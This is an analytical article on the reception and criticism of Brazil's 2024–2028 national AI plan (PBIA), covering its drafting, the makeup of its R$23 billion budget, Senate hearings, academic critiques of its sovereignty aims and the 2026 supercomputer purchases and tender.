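# Reception and criticism of the Brazilian AI plan launched by Luciana Santos

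## The plan of July 2024 and its first reception

The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), or Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, is the federal government's programme for AI from 2024 to 2028. Its slogan is "AI for the Good of All" and its headline figure is R$23 billion. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinates it. Minister Luciana Santos presented it as a proposal in July 2024, and the ministry published a final version in June 2025. Scientists, companies, civil society groups and senators have argued since then about whether the money exists, whether the plan can reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign technology companies, and how far it addresses the dangers of AI.

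Santos, a politician of the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB), has run the ministry since January 2023. She was still minister on 3 December 2026, according to Melo's political column *Lula se reúne com PCdoB na semana que vem* (2026) in the newspaper Diario de Pernambuco, but she may soon be replaced. Terra's *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026) reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who has won a fourth term, wants João Campos, the leader of the Brazilian Socialist Party, to take over the ministry. The talks were still open on 4 December, and *João Campos vai à mesa com Lula* (Melo, 2026) reported that they also covered the ministry's senior posts.

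### Why Brazil wanted a second plan

The government had already adopted an AI strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA), in 2021. Critics faulted it for having no deadlines, targets or indicators, which meant that nobody could show whether the government was carrying it out. When the Senate's Committee on Science, Technology, Innovation and Informatics took up AI policy for review in 2025, Senate papers still listed both the EBIA and the PBIA as the country's official documents on AI.

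On 7 March 2024 Lula asked the National Science Council for a better proposal, one that was "feasible", "executable" and Brazilian. The council is a presidential advisory body of ministers and representatives of universities, scientific societies and business. Jornal da Chapada (2024), a regional news site, quotes him asking for an AI policy that was "genuinely Guarani", after one of the country's Indigenous peoples. He added that it could be Yanomami instead, as long as the intelligence was "ours".

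### Four months of drafting

A working group under the ministry's executive secretariat wrote the text in about four months, with technical staff from a policy-research centre, the Center for Strategic Studies and Management (CGEE). The result was the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), a set of slides for the National Science Council's plenary on 29 July. In it the drafters called their process "highly participatory and inclusive" and gave figures to back this up:

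- six workshops with 300 participants
- 117 public, private and civil society institutions
- 38 documents from the council, with more than 300 proposals in them
- more than 30 bilateral meetings with public and private institutions.

The ministry has stood by the claim. In August 2025, Valadares repeated its wording and the main figures on the ministry's behalf in *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, and added that the process had reflected the diversity and needs of Brazilian society.

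The participation figures are respectable for four months' work. According to the minutes of the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024) meeting of 23 July, Emmanuel Tourinho, who spoke for the heads of the federal universities, found it admirable that so many actors had taken part in so little time. But the figures measure attendance rather than influence, and they combine state bodies, companies and civil society in one total. The make-up of the working group is more informative. MCTI's *AI for the Good of All* (2025), the English edition of the final version, lists its participants as several government departments, CGEE, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and some unnamed academics. The list names no digital-rights organisation.

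Council members also had very little time to comment on the latest draft, which Santos showed them on 23 July with a deadline of noon on 25 July. At the same meeting, Kelli Mafort, of the General Secretariat of the Presidency, said the government's online participation platform, Brasil Participativo, could be considered later as a way to publicise the plan. The evidence that institutions were broadly consulted is much stronger than the evidence that the general public helped shape the text.

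### What the ministry promised

One of the plan's two sorts of project is a set of 31 "immediate impact actions", which mostly apply existing tools to particular problems in health, agriculture, the environment, industry and services, education, social development and public administration. One would transcribe remote medical consultations in the public health system. Another would help doctors diagnose strokes, pneumonia and several cancers, starting with five pilot hospitals and reaching 20 in the second year. A chatbot is meant to advise 1.5 million farmers, and another system would track school attendance to reduce dropout. Some actions were hardly new, such as a company's customer-service chatbots that were already in commercial use, and the use of GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, by programmers at the state bank Caixa.

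The larger part of the plan consists of long-term projects, called structural actions, under five themes, called axes. This is how they stood in the draft that Santos showed the council:

| Axis | Actions in the draft of 23 July 2024 | What the ministry singled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure and AI development | 15 | A leading-edge supercomputer for national research |
| 2. Diffusion, training and qualification | 14 | AI training at every level of education |
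| 3. AI for better public services | 14 | Public data brought together in a "sovereign cloud" |
| 4. AI for business innovation | 12 | Green, high-capacity data centres |
| 5. Regulation and governance | 7 | A method of risk assessment and regulatory test environments |

That makes 62. *Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, an academic study from December 2024 (Johansson Neto, Costa and Gaspar), gives 54. If both counts use the same basis, the drafters merged or dropped eight in the last days before the launch.

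Most prominently, the plan promised to give Brazil one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, running on renewable energy; to build advanced language models in Portuguese, trained on national data; to keep government data in a cloud under national control; and to train and retrain people in AI on a large scale. The drafters tied the first three promises to sovereignty, meaning Brazil's ability to develop and control the AI it uses.

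The final version of 2025 kept the same total budget and the same amount for each axis, but its text was longer. The immediate actions now covered nine areas, with the addition of work and employment, and of defence, public security and cybersecurity. The ministry also separated new actions from those that Finep, the federal innovation agency, was already supporting. It loosened its definition of AI, noting that large volumes of data are usual but not essential, and said it would regularly update the annexes, which list the actions.

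The plan's emphasis also shifted. In July 2024 its opening aims included the top-five supercomputer. The equivalent list in the final version replaces this with just "computational infrastructure" at the technological frontier, and in her preface Santos called the sovereign cloud one of the most emblematic projects.

### What scientists had asked for

Eight months before the launch, a working group of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences published *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023). The group warned that Brazil could not risk being only a user of AI designed abroad. Its main request was for about R$1 billion a year for five years, possibly through a new agency modelled on Embrapii, a public body that supports industrial research. It also wanted multidisciplinary research centres, a national network of data centres under a federal institution, and scholarships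 at market rates to compete with the foreign employers who were drawing away students and professors.

On paper the ministry offered more than four times the sum. It also adopted much of the Academy's diagnosis. The final version of the plan cites the 2023 report's observation that few Brazilians get a good education, and makes the same points about the brain drain and about AI patents in Brazil that rest on foreign technology. The ministry did not take up the proposed agency in the same way. The plan lists mainly the existing science fund, state lenders and the annual budget as funding sources, with some private money.

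At the July council meeting, the Academy's representative, Jailson Bittencourt de Andrade, repeated its call for a network. He said that Santos Dumont, Brazil's existing research supercomputer, was extremely important, but that the country also needed a network of advanced computing beyond centralised supercomputers. In the final version, the ministry set itself the goal of a national network of very powerful machines.

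The Brazilian Computer Society, which represents the country's computing researchers, drew up its own plan. *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024) called for a timetable of actions up to 2030, to be set within three months of a plan's adoption, and a decision on who would judge progress and by which indicators. The EBIA had lacked these things. The PBIA improves on it in this respect, although the newer plan runs only to 2028. The ministry undertook to give each structural action a measurable goal and a deadline, and the draft of July 2024 provided for a governing council, an executive committee, regular progress reports and an observatory to follow the work.

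The society and the ministry differed more over computing power. Paes and colleagues pointed out that the most advanced processors cost more than most Brazilian research groups can afford, go out of date within a few years and may stand idle for part of that time. They therefore wanted a consortium of government and universities to run shared equipment, and suggested it might link machines the universities already owned. The ministry's best-known promise, by contrast, was one enormous computer. They differed less over language, where the society called it urgent to have AI for the "languages spoken in the country", whereas the ministry's headline commitment was to Portuguese.

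Neither document is a review of the PBIA. Their similarities to the plan suggest that its drafters listened to scientists or shared their worries, but don't show that the Academy or the society approved of the plan.

### Praise and reservations in the council

The National Science Council discussed the plan on 23 July, a week before the public launch, in the closest thing to a first review. The audience was friendly. Many of those present spoke for ministries, and several members had sent in proposals themselves. Renato Janine Ribeiro, of the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science, called the plan well prepared. Ambassador Laudemar Aguiar, for the foreign ministry, considered it ambitious and fundamental to the country's development. Hideraldo Luiz de Almeida, of an institute for smart and sustainable cities, praised its treatment of sovereignty, especially control over data.

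The reservations tell us more:

- Ribeiro asked how the plan would become popular and reach ordinary people. He recommended looking at Estonia, where, as he described it, citizens decide how to share their data.
- Aguiar found international cooperation hard to see in the text, above all with Latin America and the Caribbean.
- Tourinho was concerned about the workers whose labour makes AI possible, and whose conditions he saw getting worse.
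- Jorge Audy, for the community universities, wanted more on training, and objected that an axis on "business" innovation suggested that only companies innovate.
- Hugo Torres do Val, from the planning ministry, said it was crucial to be realistic about the actions, their objectives and the budget details.

Some of these comments had an effect. Audy and do Val both disliked the name "pilot actions", and by 29 July the drafters were calling them "immediate impact actions". Audy's axis kept its name. The final version mentions special attention to Africa and Latin America in international collaboration, which partly addresses Aguiar's point. Do Val's request was harder to meet with a change of wording, and it anticipated the longest-running complaint about the plan.

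### Industry, civil society and the Senate

The CNI had helped draft the plan, so its view was not independent. A more detached business view appeared in the same week as the final version, in Borba's *Brazil invests R$23 billion in four years to consolidate digital sovereignty*. Borba was a researcher at the think tank of ABES, the Brazilian Association of Software Companies, which published the article with a notice that the opinions were his own. He called the plan "an unprecedented milestone" for the size of the investment and the ambition of its goals, and thought it could make Brazil a reference point in Latin America.

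Borba saw a considerable gap between the strategy and Brazil's ability to carry it out, particularly in computing infrastructure. Training on the planned scale would require federal, state and local authorities, universities and companies to coordinate, which they have historically found difficult. He also warned that the supercomputer and the sovereign cloud could soon be underused or obsolete unless the government paid for maintenance, upgrades and cybersecurity as well as the purchase. The Computer Society had raised a similar concern about expensive hardware. This is a fair test of the plan, since a purchase is much easier to announce than years of running costs. On regulation, Borba made the common industry argument that overly strict rules drive away talent and investment.

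The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a civil society think tank, saw a different obstacle in Bill 2338/23, the proposed law to regulate AI. Its undated paper, *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, compared the plan with the bill and concluded that the two conflicted. ITS Rio counted 37 actions in the plan's first annex, six more than in July 2024, and found that 33 of them were for the public sector. The bill would place up to 14 extra obligations on public bodies that use AI, mainly in high-risk cases. The actions with the heaviest burden included those that matter most to the majority of Brazilians, in health and education, such as the transcription of medical consultations. ITS Rio's criticism was directed at the bill. It treated the plan's public projects as worthwhile and questioned whether the state could deliver them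 under its own rules.

In 2024 the Senate science committee held a public hearing with Minister Santos, who was to provide information on the plan at the request of Senator Izalci Lucas, according to the Senado Federal record.

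## Whether the R$23 billion was real and new

At that hearing, on 4 September 2024, Santos told the senators that the R$23 billion was already planned for in the annual budget law, the national science fund and the federal development bank, and that half of it was credit. The transcript, Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2024), shows no senator pressing her on the point.

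Eight days later the ministry's secretariat for digital transformation, SETAD, gave a presentation that reused the launch slides. SETAD's *PD&I no contexto do PBIA e Ações em curso para fortalecer IA* (2024) divides the total by source:

| Source | R$ billion, 2024–2028 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit from Finep, BNDES and others | 12.72 | 55% |
| Grants from the FNDCT | 5.57 | 24% |
| Annual budget law, apart from those grants | 2.90 | 13% |
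| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% |
| State companies | 0.43 | 2% |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% |

BNDES is the federal development bank. The FNDCT, Brazil's existing national fund for science and technology, makes grants and finances loans, many of them through Finep.

So more than half of the plan is money that borrowers must pay back. Hugo Valadares, a director at the ministry, told senators in 2025 that the loans had friendly interest rates and a grace period, and cheap credit can decide whether a company attempts a risky project. But R$1 billion lent costs the state far less than R$1 billion granted, and the headline figure adds the two together. The grants and budget-law money, which are closest to what most people would call government spending, come to R$8.47 billion, or 37% of the total. That is about R$1.7 billion a year, well above what the Academy of Sciences had requested but nowhere near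 four times as much.

### The footnote

According to a footnote, the R$2.90 billion is a projected total, "pending confirmation" in each year's budget and financial programming. A five-year plan cannot commit this money, because Congress approves federal spending one year at a time in the annual budget law (LOA), and the government may then withhold part of it.

The note is hard to reconcile with what Santos had told the Senate, and harder still with what her deputy, Luis Fernandes, said a year later. Fernandes, the ministry's executive secretary, was acting minister when he appeared before the same committee on 22 October 2025. According to Senado Federal's *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025), he said that the plan included only funding sources that were already confirmed, as the president's chief-of-staff office had requested.

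He had better grounds for saying this about the science fund, the FNDCT, because Congress had passed a law forbidding the government to freeze its money. Fernandes told the senators that without the law there would be no plan. He put the fund's share at about two thirds of the R$23 billion. Grants make up only a quarter, so he must have been counting a large amount of FNDCT lending too, which the published breakdown does not separate from BNDES credit.

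The disputed R$2.90 billion is a fairly small part of the total. Even if Congress approved none of it, about R$20 billion would remain. Anyone who doubts the headline figure would learn more by asking how that R$20 billion would have been used without the plan.

### Three meanings of "new"

Money in a plan like this can be new in three ways. Congress may appropriate funds that the government did not have before. An existing fund or bank may set aside for AI money it would otherwise have spent on something else. Or the ministry may relabel work already in progress as part of the plan. All three can be legitimate, but only the first increases what the state spends.

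New money is hard to tell apart from existing funding in the plan's largest project, Action 48, "AI solutions for the missions of New Industry Brazil", which is worth R$9.1 billion, about 40% of the whole plan. New Industry Brazil is the government's industrial policy, and the action steers lending by Finep and BNDES towards AI projects that serve its goals. Both lenders already did this kind of work. Santos told the Senate that cheap innovation credit had been popular in 2023, the year before the plan, when the government offered R$5 billion and signed contracts for R$7 billion.

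In October 2025 Fernandes presented Action 48 as perhaps the plan's most advanced result. By July, Finep had supported 596 projects with R$4.5 billion, and BNDES had supported 12 with R$1.2 billion. The total of R$5.7 billion was 63% of the five-year target, in little more than a year.

Later in the hearing Marconi Viana, a manager at BNDES, gave the bank's figures, which start in January 2023, a year and a half before the plan existed. He listed R$713 million for AI developers and applications, R$552 million for hardware and R$200 million for data centres. The first two add up to R$1.27 billion, close to the R$1.2 billion that Fernandes credited to Action 48. If they are the same loans, some of the lending counted as the plan's most advanced result came before the plan. Fernandes gave no starting date for Finep's much larger share.

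The label can still affect who gets credit. When demand for cheap credit exceeds supply, a rule that favours AI will move money to AI from other borrowers. But a loan to a company that would have obtained it anyway adds no funding for AI. The figures count loans, so they cannot show how many borrowers would have obtained theirs without the rule.

The private-sector line, by contrast, is too low. Under Brazil's information technology law, companies that receive certain tax benefits must invest in research. SETAD reports that 101 of them ran 514 projects using some form of AI in 2022, at a cost of R$965 million. The plan's figure for the whole private sector is R$1.06 billion over five years. Fernandes said the ministry had wanted to include companies' investment plans, but companies had resisted disclosing them. The R$23 billion is therefore a poor measure of total AI investment in Brazil.

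### Which projects had a grant behind them

The FNDCT grants are the clearest case of money newly set aside for AI. In September 2024 Santos spoke of the fund's ten programmes. The ministry later had an eleventh approved, called IA Brasil, specifically for the plan. A table from April 2025 on the federal portal gov.br goes through all 54 structural actions and gives the FNDCT grant expected for each. Added up by axis, in millions of reais, it looks like this:

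| Axis | Planned investment | FNDCT grants | Actions with a grant | Without one | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | 5,808 | 3,980 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Training | 1,148 | 450 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Public services | 1,758 | 115 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| 4. Business innovation | 13,760 | 1,143 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Regulation and governance | 102 | 89 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22,576 | 5,777 | 28 | 9 | 17 |

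The grants come to R$5.78 billion, slightly more than the R$5.57 billion announced at the launch. The ministry's claim is well supported here, because nine months after the launch it could name a project and a funding source for all the grant money. At least R$3.2 billion of that money belonged to the new AI programme. Another R$1.8 billion was for the supercomputer, though the ministry had not yet decided which of two FNDCT programmes would fund it.

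The nine actions without an FNDCT grant may still have other funding. They include Action 48, which runs on credit instead, as well as the R$2.3 billion action for national data centres and the R$250 million one for AI residencies, a form of practical training. Companies already pay for similar residencies under the information technology law.

The public-service projects were in a weaker position. The grant column lists 17 of the 19, worth R$1.64 billion, only as "under review". Most of that is the R$1 billion for the sovereign cloud, which Santos had told senators seven months earlier the government was "guaranteeing". The money could still come from the budget law or state companies, but the table does not show it.

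A grant could also fall well short of a project's cost. The Portuguese-language models had R$500 million of a planned R$1.1 billion. A project to develop supercomputer components and AI chips with foreign partners had R$125 million of R$765 million.

### The hearings of October 2025

Marcos Pontes, an opposition senator, was the rapporteur for the Senate committee's review of AI policy. He had been science minister when the government issued the EBIA, so he was reviewing his own strategy as well as Luciana Santos's plan. He had a motive to judge his own strategy more gently, but he found much the same faults in both.

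At the first hearing, on 8 October, Valadares reported that 74% of the listed actions had started in the first year. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025) also records him calling the text "a living plan" and saying that some of its certainties had already proved wrong. The 74% figure counts a R$4 million project the same as a R$9.1 billion one, and an action can be under way with very little spent.

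Two weeks later Fernandes gave sums. Besides the loans, he listed these items:

- R$125 million through the research council CNPq
- R$102 million from the FNDCT for Embrapii, or about R$300 million with partners' contributions
- R$100 million to integrate public databases
- R$98 million for nine national research institutes
- R$52 million for research infrastructure.

Without the partners' contributions, that makes R$477 million, about a twelfth of the R$5.7 billion in credit. The comparison is rough because Fernandes was cutting short a long presentation and mixed money already invested with projects only just selected. Still, it suggests that lending through established channels moved quickly in the first year, while the grants, which were supposed to pay for the supercomputer and most of the research, had hardly begun.

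André de Carvalho, who directs the University of São Paulo's institute of mathematics and computing, made the sharpest criticism. He has worked on AI since 1987 and is a former vice-president of the Brazilian Computer Society. He said the society felt left out of the discussions on the plan. He thought the ministry was spending too much on equipment and too little on people, and he did not expect the plan to take Brazil into the world's top 20 in AI. He also said that one of the first things to happen under the plan was a cut in funds for AI research institutions, and that he knew of one that had lost 25%.

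Carvalho has a case on the allocation, since infrastructure and development get five times as much as training. The gap is somewhat narrower than it looks, because the business axis includes another R$600 million to retain talent and R$100 million to place researchers in strategic fields. The reported cut is harder to judge, because he did not name the institution and nobody from the ministry answered him directly on it. If he was right, the cut is an example of how redistributing an existing fund can give one AI project money taken from another.

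### As much as Europe?

Santos told the Senate in 2024 that, leaving out the United States and China, Brazil's investment was comparable to that of several European countries, or even higher. Fernandes repeated the comparison in 2025 and extended it to the European Union. Neither gave a figure for any European country.

Carvalho gave a figure of €109 billion for France. The R$23 billion was worth less than €4 billion at the exchange rates of the time. His comparison is unfair because the French total consisted mostly of pledges by private investors, while Brazil's plan contains almost no private money. A fair comparison would match grants with grants and loans with loans, over the same number of years. The ministry's officials did not attempt this at either hearing, so their claim remains unproven.

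### What the Senate review found

Pontes's report, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (December 2025), assesses the EBIA and the PBIA together against nine criteria, based on official documents and the two hearings. Pontes judged eight criteria, including budgeting and monitoring, "partially met" and the ninth, risk management, insufficiently met.

Pontes's most useful finding on money is that the government had published no year-by-year table showing which budget codes make up the policy, how much Congress authorised under each and how much the government then spent. There was also no public dashboard connecting spending with results. Spending seemed to be advancing piece by piece, through infrastructure, research and business support, but Pontes gave no total to date, and on his account nobody outside the government could have calculated one. He also found no agreed division of costs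 between the federal government, the states and the municipalities, although local authorities may have to pay for the energy, connections and technical support that the projects need.

He wrote that the two documents lacked quantified goals and explicit time horizons, which is fair to the EBIA but not to the newer plan. SETAD's slides include a goal of training 20,000 professionals a year until 2028, 5,000 to develop AI and 15,000 to use it. Caetano Penna, a director of CGEE, had told the committee that the centre also had indicators for tracking each action, but that these were not in the plan. Penna expected a public dashboard by the end of 2025, but the report written that December still described the dashboard as missing.

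Even when a target is clear, meeting it may not show what the plan achieved. Fernando Filgueiras, of the education ministry, told senators that the plan called for 5,000 new undergraduate places in AI and related subjects, and that the government had authorised 8,104 in 2024 alone. The second figure includes places at private institutions, and the plan appeared only in July of that year. Pontes also found that the plan lacked a starting figure for each indicator, which would help to separate its effect from growth that was already happening.

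Pontes drafted six recommendations to the president, including a national dashboard of AI indicators, multi-year funding for the AI research centres, and a permanent body to coordinate ministries. He did not request the budget table in any of them, although the body of the report calls for spending to be traceable by programme and code.

### The package of August 2026

That omission matters for the AI package of August 2026, reportedly worth R$2.2 billion to R$2.5 billion, or about a tenth of the plan's total. The package would add to the R$23 billion only if its money came from outside the FNDCT grants, loans or budget lines already counted for 2024 to 2028. Otherwise, it carries out part of the existing plan. A table of budget codes would show where the money comes from.

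In November 2026 Nina da Hora, a Brazilian computer scientist, argued that the country's existing policies must be made to work together. Pontes had reached a similar view from the accounts. The ministry already had an interministerial working group for the plan, led by Fernandes, which met the day before the first hearing. But Pontes could not find any clear power for the plan's coordinating bodies to settle conflicts between ministries or to make funding depend on their following common standards.

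## Whether the plan can reduce dependence on foreign technology companies

The ministry defended the supercomputer, the sovereign cloud and the Portuguese-language models by arguing that Brazil relied too much on technology it did not control. In December 2024 Johansson Neto and colleagues compared the aim of reducing that reliance with the plan's budget. They used eight "key AI sovereignty enablers", which the legal scholar Luca Belli had listed the year before as what a country needs to develop AI systems and keep control of them. They assigned each of the plan's 54 structural actions to the enabler closest to its core objective, then added up the money.

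| Enabler | R$ billion | Share | Main item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 11.3 | 46% | AI projects in industry (9.1) |
| Data | 4.8 | 20% | Government cloud (1.0) |
| Computing capacity | 4.8 | 20% | Supercomputer (1.8) |
| Education | 2.8 | 11% | Keeping AI talent in companies (0.6) |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 2% | Clean power and cooling for data centres |
| Cybersecurity | 0.185 | 1% | Stronger institutions and skills |
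| Connectivity | 0 | 0% | No action centred on it |
| Regulation | 0 | 0% | No action centred on it |

The researchers' main warning was that spending on algorithms cannot by itself do much to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign technology companies, because most of it will probably go to established industries and will only work if they already have the computing power, connections and security to use it. The budget adds to this doubt because about four fifths of the algorithms money is Action 48, the lending by Finep and BNDES, and a company could spend such a loan on software that runs on an American cloud. The researchers counted budgets and did not track what borrowers buy.

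The percentages are rough. The categories add up to about R$24.4 billion, but the researchers put the total for the structural actions at R$22.5 billion and do not explain the difference. It is also hard to tell where they placed the R$2.3 billion action for data centres, which is larger than the whole electricity category and the items they call the largest under data and under computing. If it belongs under computing, computing's share is too low. The zero for regulation also depends on how they sorted the actions, since the plan has a small axis for regulation and governance. Lending to industry would still be the largest category if these actions were sorted differently.

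They acknowledged that a small budget need not mean a low priority, because different kinds of action cost different amounts and countries start from different positions. Electricity gets only 2% largely because Brazil already produces more power than it uses, mostly from renewable sources. They were more worried about cybersecurity, and questioned whether R$185 million could protect a growing number of AI systems. They were fairly hopeful about the supercomputer and the language models, and thought that home-grown technology could eventually reduce Brazil's reliance on foreign systems.

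### Three academic critiques

Costa (2025), in *Soberania Digital e Políticas públicas em Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, compared the plan's July 2024 version with the EBIA. She found the word "sovereignty" eight times in the plan and never in the EBIA, and attributed the difference to the politics of the Lula and Jair Bolsonaro governments. The word count is weak evidence because it mostly measures rhetoric. Costa's better argument is that the plan gives its actions budgets, funding sources and responsible institutions. She concluded that the plan was an advance towards digital sovereignty, but that its actions still needed implementation or monitoring.

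She also cited an index by Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira and Jeff Xiong, who rate Brazil's digital sovereignty as relatively weak. The index covers data, infrastructure, governance and technical capacity, and Brazil does not reach the "competent" level on any indicator. Costa expected the plan to improve Brazil's digital sovereignty only partly, and only if the government carried it out.

In *Entre soberania e eficiência*, Martins and Tonini (2025) argue that the ministry equates sovereignty with owning infrastructure and neglects democratic control over what the infrastructure is for. They draw on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's idea of a "technical code", the values and interests that people build into a technology and that later pass for purely technical requirements. They point out that business innovation gets 59.9% of the money, training 5% and regulation 0.5%. They also found no specific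 strategy for Indigenous peoples, quilombolas (communities descended from escaped slaves) or other traditional communities, despite the plan's commitment to cultural diversity.

The second piece of evidence is stronger. The business share consists largely of loans, and drafting rules costs far less than financing factories, so the percentages exaggerate the imbalance. Democratic control is also separate from foreign dependence, since Brazil could replace every foreign supplier and still give its citizens no say in how the state uses AI. But Martins and Tonini are right that a ministry's purchase of a computer doesn't settle who benefits.

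In *Digital sovereignty and AI governance*, Santos Júnior (2026) separates the sovereignty a government declares from the instruments it uses and the control it actually exercises. He argues that Brazil's ministry declares sovereignty under every axis of the plan but pursues it through subsidised credit. This is consistent with the plan's budget, 55% of which is credit. By contrast, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies on deregulation, faster permits, export controls and the export of complete packages of American technology.

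Good intentions may not be enough, because Washington can influence which chips other countries can buy and Brazil has no similar hold over the United States. Cheap loans may help Brazilian companies build AI products without changing that imbalance. Like the other two critiques, this one is based on documents, so it can cover the plan's design but not its results.

### Foreign clouds and the government's own

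While the ministry was drawing up its plans, foreign cloud companies were expanding in Brazil. According to Brookings' *An unexpected opening for US-Brazil tech cooperation*, Amazon Web Services committed $1.8 billion in 2024 to enlarging its data centres there, and Microsoft announced $2.7 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure. Their combined $4.5 billion is more than the government planned to invest, lend and attract for AI over five years. Johansson Neto and colleagues converted that budget, which covers all 54 structural actions, to $3.9 billion at the November 2024 exchange rate. In the United States, the private Stargate project plans to spend $500 billion on five data centres.

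Scale is also a problem for the plan's language models. The ministry set aside R$1.1 billion, or about $190 million, for Portuguese datasets and a large language model, which it hoped to build in 12 months. Costa called the goal audacious and quoted estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million on computing to train GPT-4 and Google spent $191 million on Gemini Ultra. Those models are now several generations old. A smaller model that handles Brazilian Portuguese and Brazilian culture well may still be worth having, and is a more realistic aim than catching up with the leading companies.

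The government also wants foreign investment. In September 2025 it announced Redata, which offers tax incentives to data centres that run on clean energy in exchange for commitments to research, innovation and national computing capacity. Brookings sees this as an opportunity if people in Brazil and the region can use the capacity. A data centre in Brazil may bring investment and keep data in the country, but a foreign owner still decides on prices and upgrades. Costa notes that Microsoft sells a product called Cloud for Sovereignty, and she objects to companies marketing a political idea as a service.

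The ministry's main proposal for reducing dependence on foreign companies was the sovereign cloud, a secure, non-public service for the government's confidential documents. Santos had promised it to the Senate, but its grant was still under review in April 2025. Ayres reported for Reuters that in August 2026 the government announced plans for a Brazilian cloud service through public-private partnerships. Such partnerships could bring in money and expertise that the state lacks. If the service holds confidential data, however, its independence will depend on the contracts, especially on who can read the data and which country's laws bind the private partner.

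### From one supercomputer to two

The supercomputer is the best test of the sovereignty aim because the original promise, R$1.8 billion for one of the world's top five machines, was specific. Johansson Neto and colleagues described the project as an upgrade of Santos Dumont, which the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) runs.

In August 2026 Santos said the government had rewritten the plan. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower* quotes her as saying that Brazil would buy two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, each among the ten most powerful in the world. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) put the cost at R$2 billion. At the official announcement on 20 August, which Lula attended, the figure was R$2.3 billion, all from the FNDCT and to be paid in phases.

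| | Rio Grande do Norte | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About R$1 billion | R$1.3 billion |
| Supplier | Open tender; officials expect the US chipmaker Nvidia to win | Huawei and iFlytek, both Chinese |
| Main use | Large AI models for government, researchers and companies | General and specialised language models |
| Timetable | In operation by the end of 2027 | Cooperation to start in July 2027 |

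The government now claimed a likely place in the top ten only for the first machine, and only for AI processing. This is a lower rank than the one promised in 2024, and on a different scale. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, gives an expected capacity of 7,200 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, but the figure means little unless the government also states their precision, since AI computers reach much higher speeds at low precision. The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026) advised readers to treat the ranking as an ambition, because officials had given no specification to support it.

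The supercomputer did not exist when it was announced. Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, reported that the government had chosen a site, a technology park in Macaíba, near Natal, but had not yet published the tender. Correio do Brasil's *Presidente valoriza lançamento de supercomputador, no Nordeste* (2026) was less careful, and described the equipment on the day of the announcement as "ready" to become part of the plan.

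### The case for limited sovereignty

The government defended the new approach by saying, "The strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country." Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, had made a similar argument in June. The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither Latin America nor Europe was leading in AI, and that Brazil should draw capital and technology from both the US and China without picking a side.

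Brazil had already begun to work with China. Digital Watch's *Serpro joins Brazil-China AI cooperation protocol* reports an agreement between the ministry, the federal data-processing company Serpro and iFlytek. Acting minister Luis Fernandes said it was meant to lead to joint development and the transfer of knowledge to Brazil. Without these, replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one would exchange one dependency for another.

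The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on which chips Nvidia may sell and to whom, so having both Nvidia and Huawei machines gives Brazil some protection. If a rule change cut off parts or upgrades for one computer, researchers would still have the other. The Next Web points out that the two machines need separate software and separate groups of specially trained engineers, and that they cannot be combined for one large job. The government had also not said whether US export rules applied to the Nvidia equipment, or whether the Huawei project would breach any American restrictions.

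The two purchases cannot give Brazil full sovereignty, if that means control of the whole chain from the chip upwards, but they could give it a more limited kind, over the data and the models. The Next Web argues that this still has value, since training a Portuguese-language model on Brazilian data inside the country is quite different from renting computers in Virginia. This is the most convincing defence of the purchases, but it depends on Brazilians being able to run and repair the machines and to move their models elsewhere if a supplier fails them.

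Only a small part of the effort goes to the chips themselves. In August the government announced a partnership with Spain to develop semiconductors based on RISC-V, an open design standard that no single company owns. Grants covered less than a fifth of the budget for the PBIA's own chip project. Brazilian chips are unlikely to replace Nvidia's or Huawei's in these machines by 2028.

### The tender

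The rules for the Rio Grande do Norte machine show how difficult it is to write even limited sovereignty into a contract. A foundation that supports the LNCC, known as FACC, is running the tender, with an estimated value of R$959 million. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) warned on 6 October that the rulebook left gaps and that the next president could undo the project. Two days later Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, reported that FACC had postponed the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November and had changed the scoring:

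| Criterion | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical merit | 70% | 70% |
| National production | None | 20% |
| Price | 30% | 10% |

When bids are scored, national production can now count for twice as much as price. To earn those points, a bidder must show that it follows the Basic Production Process, a federal standard that sets which manufacturing steps must take place in Brazil. This may create factory work, but Queiroz notes that foreign manufacturers could still design and control the accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing. Brazil may pay more for local assembly without learning much about these chips.

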